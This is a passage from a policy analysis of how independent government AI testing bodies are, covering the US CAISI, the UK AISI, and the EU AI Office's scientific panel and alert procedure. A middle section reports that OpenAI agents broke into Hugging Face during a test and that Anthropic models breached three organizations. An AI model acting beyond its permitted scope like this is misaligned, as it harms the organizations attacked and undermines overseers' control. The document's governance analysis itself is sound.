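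Nobody has reported that Clayton changed an AI assessment. He could make such a charge less plausible by letting the chair of the National Intelligence Council approve AI assessments without him, and by giving Congress's intelligence committees the same text that the force receives. It would be simpler for someone else to chair the force, with Clayton attending to report what the agencies know.

### AISI and the prime minister

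AISI began in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The move probably reduces one conflict of interest, because the science department is responsible for helping the AI industry grow. But it also brings AISI closer to the prime minister, whose policies its findings could call into question.

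AISI has no legal personality separate from its department, so its contracts and money belong to the department, and it can't go to court to stop a minister from suppressing a report. Its independence depends on ministers' restraint and on the embarrassment they would suffer if its scientists resigned in protest.

AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. Kendall wanted this sort of closeness. She can explain a test result to the prime minister without waiting for several layers of officials to summarize it, and she can tell AISI which decisions are coming. But she also helps the prime minister make policy, and tests she shares responsibility for may later show that the policy was a mistake. Clayton has a similar conflict of interest but much more power over the people producing the evidence. Britain could ease Leung's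 conflict by having a colleague with no advisory role sign off on any AISI report that bears on her advice.

AISI also has ties to GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects government networks. In September 2025 the government appointed a former GCHQ chief AI officer as the institute's interim director. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Evaluators need security expertise like GCHQ's to judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter against a well-defended target. But GCHQ's interests can differ from the public's. It sometimes exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it may want a flaw that a model has found to stay secret. Nobody has reported that GCHQ influenced AISI's findings in this way.

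According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI because it contributes to the work of regulators and other agencies. Its placement can't fully explain this, since it also has several times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Still, AISI's record is evidence against the idea that a testing body has to keep its distance to do useful work.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in October 2026 in The House, a magazine about Parliament, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI's position is difficult because AI companies cooperate with it voluntarily. They might show its evaluators less if a regulator could use the findings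 to block a model, but they can ignore findings they dislike if nobody can act on them.

In November the Commons committee proposed a new regulator, which would address the complaint that AISI lacks authority. But companies would still know that the regulator's evidence came from AISI. The regulator would probably need a legal right to demand access, because otherwise AISI would have to rely on the goodwill of companies that its evidence might hurt.

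### Who can redirect, defund or abolish an institute

Governments can organize such a body in several other ways. An executive agency is part of a ministry but has its own chief executive and usually a published agreement about its work. An independent statutory body has its duties and some of its freedoms set out in law. A body that reports to parliament works for legislators instead of ministers. The table describes the usual arrangements, though details vary between countries.

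| Placement | Who can redirect it | Who can cut its money | Who can abolish it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | The minister | The minister, within limits set by the legislature | The minister | AISI, CAISI, Canada's institute |
| Executive agency | The minister, usually in writing | The minister, within limits set by the legislature | The minister | Japan's institute comes close |
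| Independent statutory body | The legislature, or ministers where the law allows | The finance ministry or the legislature | The legislature | UK Food Standards Agency |
| Body reporting to parliament | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature | US Government Accountability Office |

Canada's institute belongs to the federal department responsible for innovation and industry, so it has much the same problem as CAISI. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has its own president and legal personality but answers to the ministry in charge of industry. The agency adds a layer of management between the minister and the evaluators, but the minister is still responsible for promoting industry.

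Executive agency status offers little protection against abolition. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, British Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced that he was scrapping Public Health England, an executive agency of his department, which he could do without a vote in Parliament. The agency had made mistakes, but critics suspected that ministers also wanted to blame it for their own.

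A law protects an institute's independence only if it limits what ministers can do. South Korea's institute is part of a state-funded research center, and the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister operate such an institute. This gives it a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI has, but leaves it under the minister's direction. The EU's AI Office likewise has legal powers but is part of the European Commission.

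Legislators can also turn against a body that works for them. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for its members. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, and the office closed, although Congress has never repealed the law that created it. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. In Britain, the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so a body that depends on a Commons vote for its money isn't entirely safe from ministers either.

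An AI institute is probably best set up as a statutory body with a right to brief the head of government directly. Kent and Kendall argued mainly about how closely analysts should work with policymakers, which is a separate question from who can dismiss the analysts or close their office. An evaluator can meet a prime minister every week and still write freely if the prime minister can't remove her for an unwelcome finding. She may still soften a report to please someone she sees so often, so the law should also let the institute publish its findings without the prime minister's approval.

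## The EU AI Office and its independent scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack, but it is legally part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission also chose the 60 outside experts on the scientific panel, and it decides what to do when the panel sends the Office a qualified alert about a model.

### An office inside the Commission

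The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan, according to Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. The AI Act then defined the Office as a function of the Commission and made every reference to the Office in the Act count as a reference to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. If the Office's staff conclude that a developer has broken the law, the Commission makes the formal decision to order a change or impose a fine.

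The Office also depends on the Commission for its staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. An Associated Press report carried by Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, says the EU had already added 38 people, but this probably refers to the same proposal. The AI Act also does not give the Office's evaluators a right to publish findings that their superiors would prefer to withhold.

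The AI Office's superiors in the European Commission have other policies to protect. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) describes the Office as part of an effort both to foster AI in Europe and to protect the public interest. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the most important thing is to speed up the creation of European foundation models, so that Europe doesn't depend on Chinese and American ones (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). An evaluator who found a serious flaw in a model from Mistral AI, a French developer, would be bringing bad news to her own commissioner. CAISI's evaluators are in a similar position when they test American models.

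Being part of the European Commission does give the Office some protection from national governments. The Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. A French minister can lobby for Mistral but can't order the Office to go easy on it, whereas a British minister or an American cabinet secretary could give that order to a testing unit in their own department. The treaty doesn't protect the Office's evaluators from pressure by the commissioners.

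### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The European Commission may appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. If there are suitable applicants, each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, must have between one and three nationals on the panel. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from these 30 countries.

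Member states pressed for the national quotas and had leverage because they had to approve the regulation, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, who advises a German member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that make them.

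The Commission announced the panel's 60 experts on June 1, 2026. All 27 EU countries have at least one national on the panel, and 49 of the experts come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as its chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Most members work in universities, but the quotas left room for some of the testers Zenner wanted. One is Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release.

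During their terms, experts may not have a job or contract with an AI provider (the Act's word for a developer) that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations. The Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

The ban on contracts applies to experts but doesn't mention their employers. A developer could therefore pay a testing organization whose head sits on the panel, although the head's declaration should reveal the link. Former employees of developers may also serve, and two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. A stricter rule would make the panel look more independent, but it might exclude many people who know how the leading companies test their models.

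### Independence from the Commission

The AI Act says that the panel's experts "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", which includes commissioners. Members who dropped a warning because a commissioner told them to would be breaking the law. This rule matters because the Commission, like AI providers, may want a particular answer, and the same article makes "independence from any provider" a condition of joining the panel but sets no similar condition about the Commission.

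Indirect politicization of the panel could begin without anyone giving an order. The Commission can decline to reappoint experts after two years, so those who hope for a second term have a reason to avoid annoying it. It also assigns experts to tasks after consulting the chair, whom it formally appoints on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat, which handles conflicts of interest and has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

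This danger is probably smaller than it would be for civil servants. Most members have jobs elsewhere, so losing a part-time role would do them little harm. The Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality, and not for an unwelcome opinion. A single, longer, non-renewable term would remove most of the remaining temptation.

### How a qualified alert works

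The panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions when its developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)).

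The procedure has five steps:

1. **Drafting.** Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time without waiting for a request. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members who start an alert themselves work on it unpaid.
2. **Gathering evidence.** Members can rely on published research. If they need a company's documents, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) must get permission from a third of the panel to ask the Office for them. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the company supplies.
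3. **Voting.** A majority of all members must approve the alert, which means 31 of 60.
4. **Sending.** The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and add any other information the panel considers relevant.
5. **Deciding.** The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to launch measures or close it. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

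The Commission "may" use these powers after an alert but doesn't have to. The Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. It must inform the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, before launching measures. It doesn't have to inform the Board if it closes the alert, so national governments might not learn that the panel had sent one.

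The public might not learn of an alert either. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation doesn't list alerts among the items to publish. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, but even then the secretariat could withhold it to protect trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is vague enough to cover a trade dispute with Washington. Experts who reveal confidential material can lose their seats, so they couldn't easily publicize an alert that the Office had closed.

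### A hypothetical alert

Suppose a panel member reads two studies suggesting that a new model can break into hospital networks with almost no human help. She wants the developer's own test records before she accuses anyone. If the Commission makes her rapporteur, she might spend two weeks collecting the 20 permissions she needs. The Office then takes its two weeks to approve the request, and the developer gets four weeks to reply.

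By week eight she and two colleagues have the records, which seem to confirm the danger. The other 57 members must vote without seeing them. In week nine, 45 members vote, and 30 support the alert. It fails despite this two-to-one majority because it needs 31 votes. She persuades two absent colleagues to vote, and the panel sends the alert in week ten.

On the last day of its two-week deadline, the Office asks for more evidence. The alert no longer counts as complete, so the deadline lapses. The panel replies in week 14 and the Office gets another two weeks, which end almost four months after the member first read the studies. The Office may then decide to ask the developer for information.

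Each of these delays has a legitimate purpose, since developers have real trade secrets and a false alarm could cost a company a lot of money. The panel could move much faster by voting within days on published evidence alone, but the Office would find it easier to dismiss the resulting alert. The panel's rules of procedure could also affect its speed, because the regulation lets them include a silence procedure, in which members who don't object usually count as agreeing.

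The weakest point is the Office's power to restart the two-week period as often as it likes and then close the alert without explanation. The Commission could correct this without weakening its control over enforcement by limiting itself to one request for more evidence, giving written reasons for closing an alert, and publishing a redacted version after a fixed period.

### What the Office has done with its powers

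The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 29 the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Virkkunen instead put the numbers at about 10 companies for the safety questions and about 20 for copyright, and said that Chinese companies were among them.

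The hardest case so far began before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in similar circumstances. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. All the companies had answered the August questions by early November, but on November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* in Diário de Notícias. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed.

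Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked full information and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if the law requires it to report incidents.

The Office has also opened an anonymous channel where people who work with AI providers can report concerns about companies (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The Office has no equivalent of the intelligence agencies' analytic ombudsman, so an evaluator there who believed that a superior had softened a finding would have to use the EU's general whistleblowing rules for staff.

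The scientific panel helped with the incidents by holding a special meeting about loss of control on October 9 and then contributing questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At its second regular meeting, on November 23, members were still scoping their first projects on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

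The Commission has not announced a qualified alert, but it may be able to keep one secret, so the panel could have sent one. Or the panel may have seen little need for an alert, since the Office was already questioning the two companies and had accepted the panel's suggestions. The procedure will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the Commission would rather not pursue.

The law may also limit what an alert can achieve. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the agents' attacks. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face attack, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A developer could cite the same exemption to contest an alert about an unreleased model, even though the panel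 might have issued the alert to prevent that release.

All the enforcement steps the Commission has announced are requests for information. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament whom Zenner advises, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. He belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so he isn't an obvious opponent. But four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and requesting information is a normal way to begin.

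### Pressure from Washington, companies and member states

The United States has openly threatened the EU over its digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU. If it fined OpenAI, it would have to deal with any American tariffs that followed, and exporters of cars and wine would complain to the commissioners who had approved the fine.

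In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, urged the Commission to suspend important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused to postpone the rules on general-purpose models. It later proposed to delay the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Its reasons included compliance costs and slower innovation, according to a document published by the Council of the EU. The resulting law took effect in July 2026 and moved the main high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*).

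These delays show that industry and governments can change the Commission's timetable, but they aren't evidence that anyone has changed a finding about a model, and no published report alleges that. Some of the pressure is for stricter enforcement. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the letter; its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk.

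### Other EU bodies

The EU has written stronger guarantees of independence for other bodies. The table compares the panel with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the national data protection authorities and the European Central Bank.

| Body | What the law says about independence | Who appoints its members | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientific panel | Experts "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" (AI Act, Article 68) | The Commission | Two years, renewable |
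| EFSA's scientific panels | Experts must "act independently of any external influence" (Regulation 178/2002, Article 37) | EFSA's management board | Five years, renewable |
| National data protection authorities | Each acts "with complete independence" (General Data Protection Regulation, Article 52) | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | At least four years |
| European Central Bank | It may not "seek or take instructions from Union institutions, bodies, offices or agencies" (Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 130) | EU leaders appoint the executive board | Eight years, not renewable |

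The AI panel's clause is about as strong as the others. The panels differ in who appoints their members, how long members serve and whether they have an organization of their own. EFSA has its own legal personality, director and staff. It must publish its panels' opinions, including minority views, while the Commission and member states decide what to do about a risky pesticide or additive. The EU created EFSA in 2002, after the BSE crisis, largely to separate risk assessment from those decisions.

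Courts have also enforced the clause on data protection. In 2012, in a case brought by the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria's data protection authority lacked complete independence because its office was integrated into the Federal Chancellery, its managing member was a federal official under supervision, and the chancellor had an unlimited right to information about its work. The Commission's own AI Office would fail the same test, since it is a unit of a larger department and follows that department's plan. Data protection authorities have a special need for independence because they police governments as well as companies, but the AI Office may also have to report facts that embarrass its parent department.

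The central bank has the strongest protection, because its independence is written into a treaty that member states can change only unanimously. Few people would want AI regulation to be that hard to change while the technology develops so quickly.

### The argument for a separate agency

Keeping enforcement in the Commission let the EU start quickly. The Office existed before the AI Act became law, whereas a new agency would have needed its own legislation, management and location. EFSA's founding law passed in January 2002, but EU leaders did not agree on Parma, Italy, as its permanent home until December 2003.

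EU law also limits what an agency may do. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled that Europe's executive couldn't hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. The court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades in an emergency under precise conditions. Deciding whether a model's risks justify withdrawing it from the market involves a lot of discretion, so an agency with that power might lose in court.

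The third reason is accountability. Someone should answer to voters for a decision that could cost billions of euros. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, and its members can question the people responsible. In 2026 its internal market committee invited Virkkunen and the Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, to a hearing on Anthropic's Mythos model (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*).

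These are good reasons for the Commission to decide on fines and withdrawals, but they don't require it to control the assessment as well. An agency that tested models and published its findings would exercise little of the discretion that worried the court in *Meroni*, and the Commission would still answer for how it acted on those findings. The EU already separates assessment from decision-making in this way for food safety.

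Such an agency would take years to build and would compete with the Office for scarce specialists. It would also need a narrow mandate. Ireland's government has proposed a national AI office as a separate statutory body, but the enterprise minister would appoint its board, and its functions would include promoting AI adoption (Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme Of AI Bill*). EFSA relies heavily on safety studies that companies supply, and an AI agency would similarly depend on companies for access to models. Until the EU creates such an agency, it could get part of the benefit by giving the scientific panel its own small staff and the right to publish its alerts.

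## Leaders, staff and money

Experts would gain little from the right to publish an alert if they expected to lose their jobs for using it. Governments usually decide who leads a testing body, whom it hires and how much it can spend. These decisions can change the body's findings even if no minister ever mentions a finding.

### How jobs and budgets affect a report

An unexplained dismissal, like the one at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2025, can make the remaining staff write more cautiously. Leaving the post empty attracts less attention and can have a similar effect. A permanent head has time to argue with her department over a paragraph, and her reputation suffers if she gives way. An acting head often has another job to do. He may also want the permanent post, and the officials he would be arguing with control the appointment.

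Hiring influences assessments more slowly. If officials appoint only people who already doubt that AI is dangerous, or only people who already fear it, they won't need to pressure staff later. Low pay also affects who stays, because an institute that pays far less than AI companies will mostly keep people who care a great deal about the work or have no better offer.

A threatened budget cut can take a larger share of an institute's payroll than of its total budget. An institute with $10 million a year might spend $8 million on salaries and $2 million on computing contracts it can't cancel. A 20 percent cut would have to come entirely out of salaries, reducing payroll by a quarter. Staff can work this out before they write a report that the budget committee will read.

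### CAISI's directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither had a permanent head while people feared layoffs at both, according to Fortune (2025).

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. He lasted only days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that he was removed because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

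According to the department's own account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. This doesn't really conflict with reports that he spent four days in the job, since most people are still onboarding on their fourth day. The account doesn't explain why the department changed direction.

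If the Post's account is right, hostility to Anthropic explains the director's removal better than a general concern about conflicts of interest. Officials could reasonably have worried about a director judging the models of a company he had just left, but they could have checked his work history before choosing him and kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. They also kept Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety, although his conflict was weaker because he had left the company years earlier.

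Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He later spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed on July 20 that he was resigning after three months in the post. An official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

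The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning an interim term. The later account could still be true, because the department needed somebody quickly after Burns left, and the new NIST director was already reviewing candidates when Fall resigned. NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason for Fall's departure. During his three months at CAISI, the White House told it to stop publishing assessments, but none of these reports connects that instruction to his resignation.

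NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on June 30, then became CAISI's acting head. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the post was still vacant 16 weeks later, when the Associated Press reported on the center. The department doesn't appear to have filled it since.

CAISI may also have lost senior staff to the White House. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. That would have been around April, when the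 department replaced Burns. The informal reporting that the AP described in November may be part of the same plan. A permanent director could at least have argued about who would replace the three officials and whether those officials could still sign off on CAISI's reports.

### The labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures for political purposes.

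The bureau routinely revises its job figures, partly because some employers return its survey late. Career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished, so she would have had trouble rigging them alone. Trump himself gave the reason for her removal, so the statisticians did not have to guess at it, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts did when they lost their director.

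A new commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics who wanted to please the president would have trouble falsifying the job figures. The bureau publishes its methods, many people work on each estimate, and economists can compare the result with tax records and private payroll data. An AI evaluator who wanted to soften a forecast would face fewer obstacles, because a small team may produce it and outsiders may have nothing to compare it with.

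The dismissal came in a year when the government's statistical agencies lost many of their staff through layoffs and buyouts. In December 2025, the American Statistical Association published its findings on the damage, which The Independent's *Scores of government statisticians are gone, leaving data at risk, report says* summarizes:

| Agency | Staff lost |
|---|---|
| National Center for Education Statistics | 95% |
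| Social Security Administration's research and statistics office | Almost half |
| Energy Information Administration, Economic Research Service and National Agricultural Statistics Service | 25% to 40% each |
| Census Bureau | At least 15% |

Agencies canceled a survey of farmworkers and delayed or discontinued reports on the energy industry. Cuts like these can prevent a finding even if nobody dislikes it.

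Staff losses can also make the remaining findings less precise. In a simple random sample, the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so an agency that collects a quarter less data has a margin about 15 percent wider. The same applies to an AI institute that can afford fewer test runs. A company that dislikes a result can then correctly point out that the result is uncertain.

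The association's researchers acknowledged they had little detailed information because the agencies wouldn't provide it. The association also represents statisticians, who have an interest in statistical jobs. But the researchers included Nancy Potok, who was chief statistician during Trump's first term, and the largest losses are too big to depend on fine details. The researchers also criticized the administration for leaving important posts vacant and giving others to political appointees who already had jobs.

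Mark Calabria, who became US chief statistician in July 2025, objects to treating independence and accountability as opposites. "Everything in government is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability," he said when asked whether the statistical agencies were becoming politicized. He has a point. Taxpayers pay for these agencies, and a commissioner who does bad work should not be able to keep her job by claiming independence.

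But a commissioner can be accountable for her work without being accountable for the number it produces. A president could fairly dismiss her for missing deadlines, wasting money or using methods that other statisticians reject, as long as he produced the evidence. He should also be willing to dismiss her when the same methods produce good news. It is hard to believe that Trump would have fired McEntarfer over a report of 300,000 new jobs. Calabria added that the aim is for the data to give "the right answer", which is a reasonable aim if he meant an accurate one.

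### Hiring from AI companies

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a company that builds them. An institute that refuses to hire them will miss dangers that only an insider would think to look for, but one that hires them will have evaluators who have friends at the companies they assess, own shares in them and may later work for them. Kelly, for example, joined Anthropic after leaving the US institute. There is no evidence that the prospect of such a job affected her work at the institute, but any evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has a reason not to annoy the companies she might join.

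Secondments create a more direct conflict, because a company that lends an employee to the government for a year expects her back. The main US program for such exchanges, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, some nonprofits and other levels of government, but not ordinary companies. An AI institute can use it to borrow academics. A developer's employee could still teach evaluators how the company's systems work, but she shouldn't help assess those systems.

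Shares give evaluators a financial stake in what they write. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. He had been there for four months, and employees' shares vest only after six. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he therefore no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This removes one reason to doubt his warning, though the warning may still be wrong. By contrast, someone who held $1 million of Anthropic shares in late November would have gained $150,000 when the price rose 15 percent on rumors about encryption.

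US law generally makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Selling the shares that create the conflict is the cleanest solution, and officials who have to do so can often postpone the tax. However, shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell.

Officials who keep a conflicting interest can recuse themselves from the decisions it affects. This is easier for an evaluator than for a director. In an institute that tests five companies' models, an evaluator who came from one company can work on the other four companies' models. A director who came from that company would have to hand over a fifth of the institute's work, and perhaps every report that ranked the companies against one another, because a poor result for one developer helps its rivals.

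British MPs have raised this problem about a different kind of public body. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026, Anthropic gave him a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September 4 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, how it would keep commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too large to manage through recusal. She requested a reply by September 18.

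ARIA does not assess models for the government, and its program directors, rather than its chair, choose most of its projects. But recusal only keeps Clifford out of discussions, and he will still know what he has already learned about research that might interest Anthropic. Such a conflict would almost certainly be too serious for the head of a testing institute, because she would know about rivals' unreleased models and the weaknesses her staff had found in them.

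Former employees may also be unable to say what they know. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. The company dropped the practice and released most former staff from those terms. Companies still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, which they need to protect trade secrets. A government could require developers to waive these agreements for safety information given to its evaluators. Until then, an institute should ask recruits what they have signed before assigning them to evaluate a model.

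The law also restricts officials who leave for a company. A US official may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific case she worked on personally, but she can usually take the job and advise the company behind the scenes. A longer wait before joining a developer would reduce evaluators' temptation to please it, but would also discourage good candidates, who already give up a lot of money to work in government. Institutes could pay departing evaluators during a six-month wait, though CAISI would struggle to afford it.

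### The budgets of AISI and CAISI

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ, mostly because of how they treat a loan to CAISI. The AP put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer put it at about $15 million, with AISI's almost six times as large. In 2026 CAISI received $10 million from Congress and was also using a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer included half of the loan in that year's total, while the AP counted only the annual allocation.

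AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The table compares that with CAISI's current funding and with two proposals before Congress.

| What is counted | CAISI's funding | AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Annual allocation | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Annual allocation and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 4.4 |
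| Great American AI Act, as drafted | $100 million | 0.9 |

The AP's "one-eighth" is slightly lower than the first ratio, probably because of rounding or a different exchange rate. The $10 million figure better reflects what CAISI can count on, because the loan will run out.

The last two rows show what Congress would authorize. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate spending law. Some lawmakers tried to put more than $20 million into the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule limited how much a bill could authorize.

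AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and, by Transformer's figures, somewhat less than twice as much money per person. It can spend the extra money on computing, research grants or better pay.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the US government's classified tests of AI models, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. If it can't do its share, the Treasury and the National Security Agency will probably have more say over the tests. Staff cuts can also hurt a government that wants to promote AI. Lawfare pointed out that officials may struggle to decide when and how to invest in AI without advice from leading researchers.

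### Protecting leaders and staff

A fixed term is probably the most familiar protection for the head of a public body, but it can be weak. Trump fired McEntarfer about 18 months into her four-year term. The law sets a commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed" and doesn't limit the reasons for removal.

A stronger law would let the government remove an institute's head only for causes such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and would require it to publish its reasons. Ministers would find it harder to remove a mediocre director, but that is an acceptable drawback if the law defines neglect clearly. In the United States, court rulings on the president's removal power may limit such protections. A requirement to publish reasons would be easier to defend in court, and would have forced the Commerce Department to explain what it meant by a different direction.

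The law should also cover vacancies, since a government that can't easily dismiss a director may wait for her term to end and not replace her. CAISI's directorship doesn't require Senate confirmation, so the usual federal time limits on acting officials don't apply. Congress could set a deadline for naming a successor and have a career deputy take over automatically.

Multi-year budgets make it harder for legislators to punish an institute for a report. If they fund it for five years at a time, they set most of its budget before they know what it will find. They can still pass a law to take the money back, but they would have to do it openly. The disadvantage is that the institute can't easily get more money when AI advances faster than expected. Fees on developers would reduce the institute's dependence on legislators, but it might then worry about losing the companies' money.

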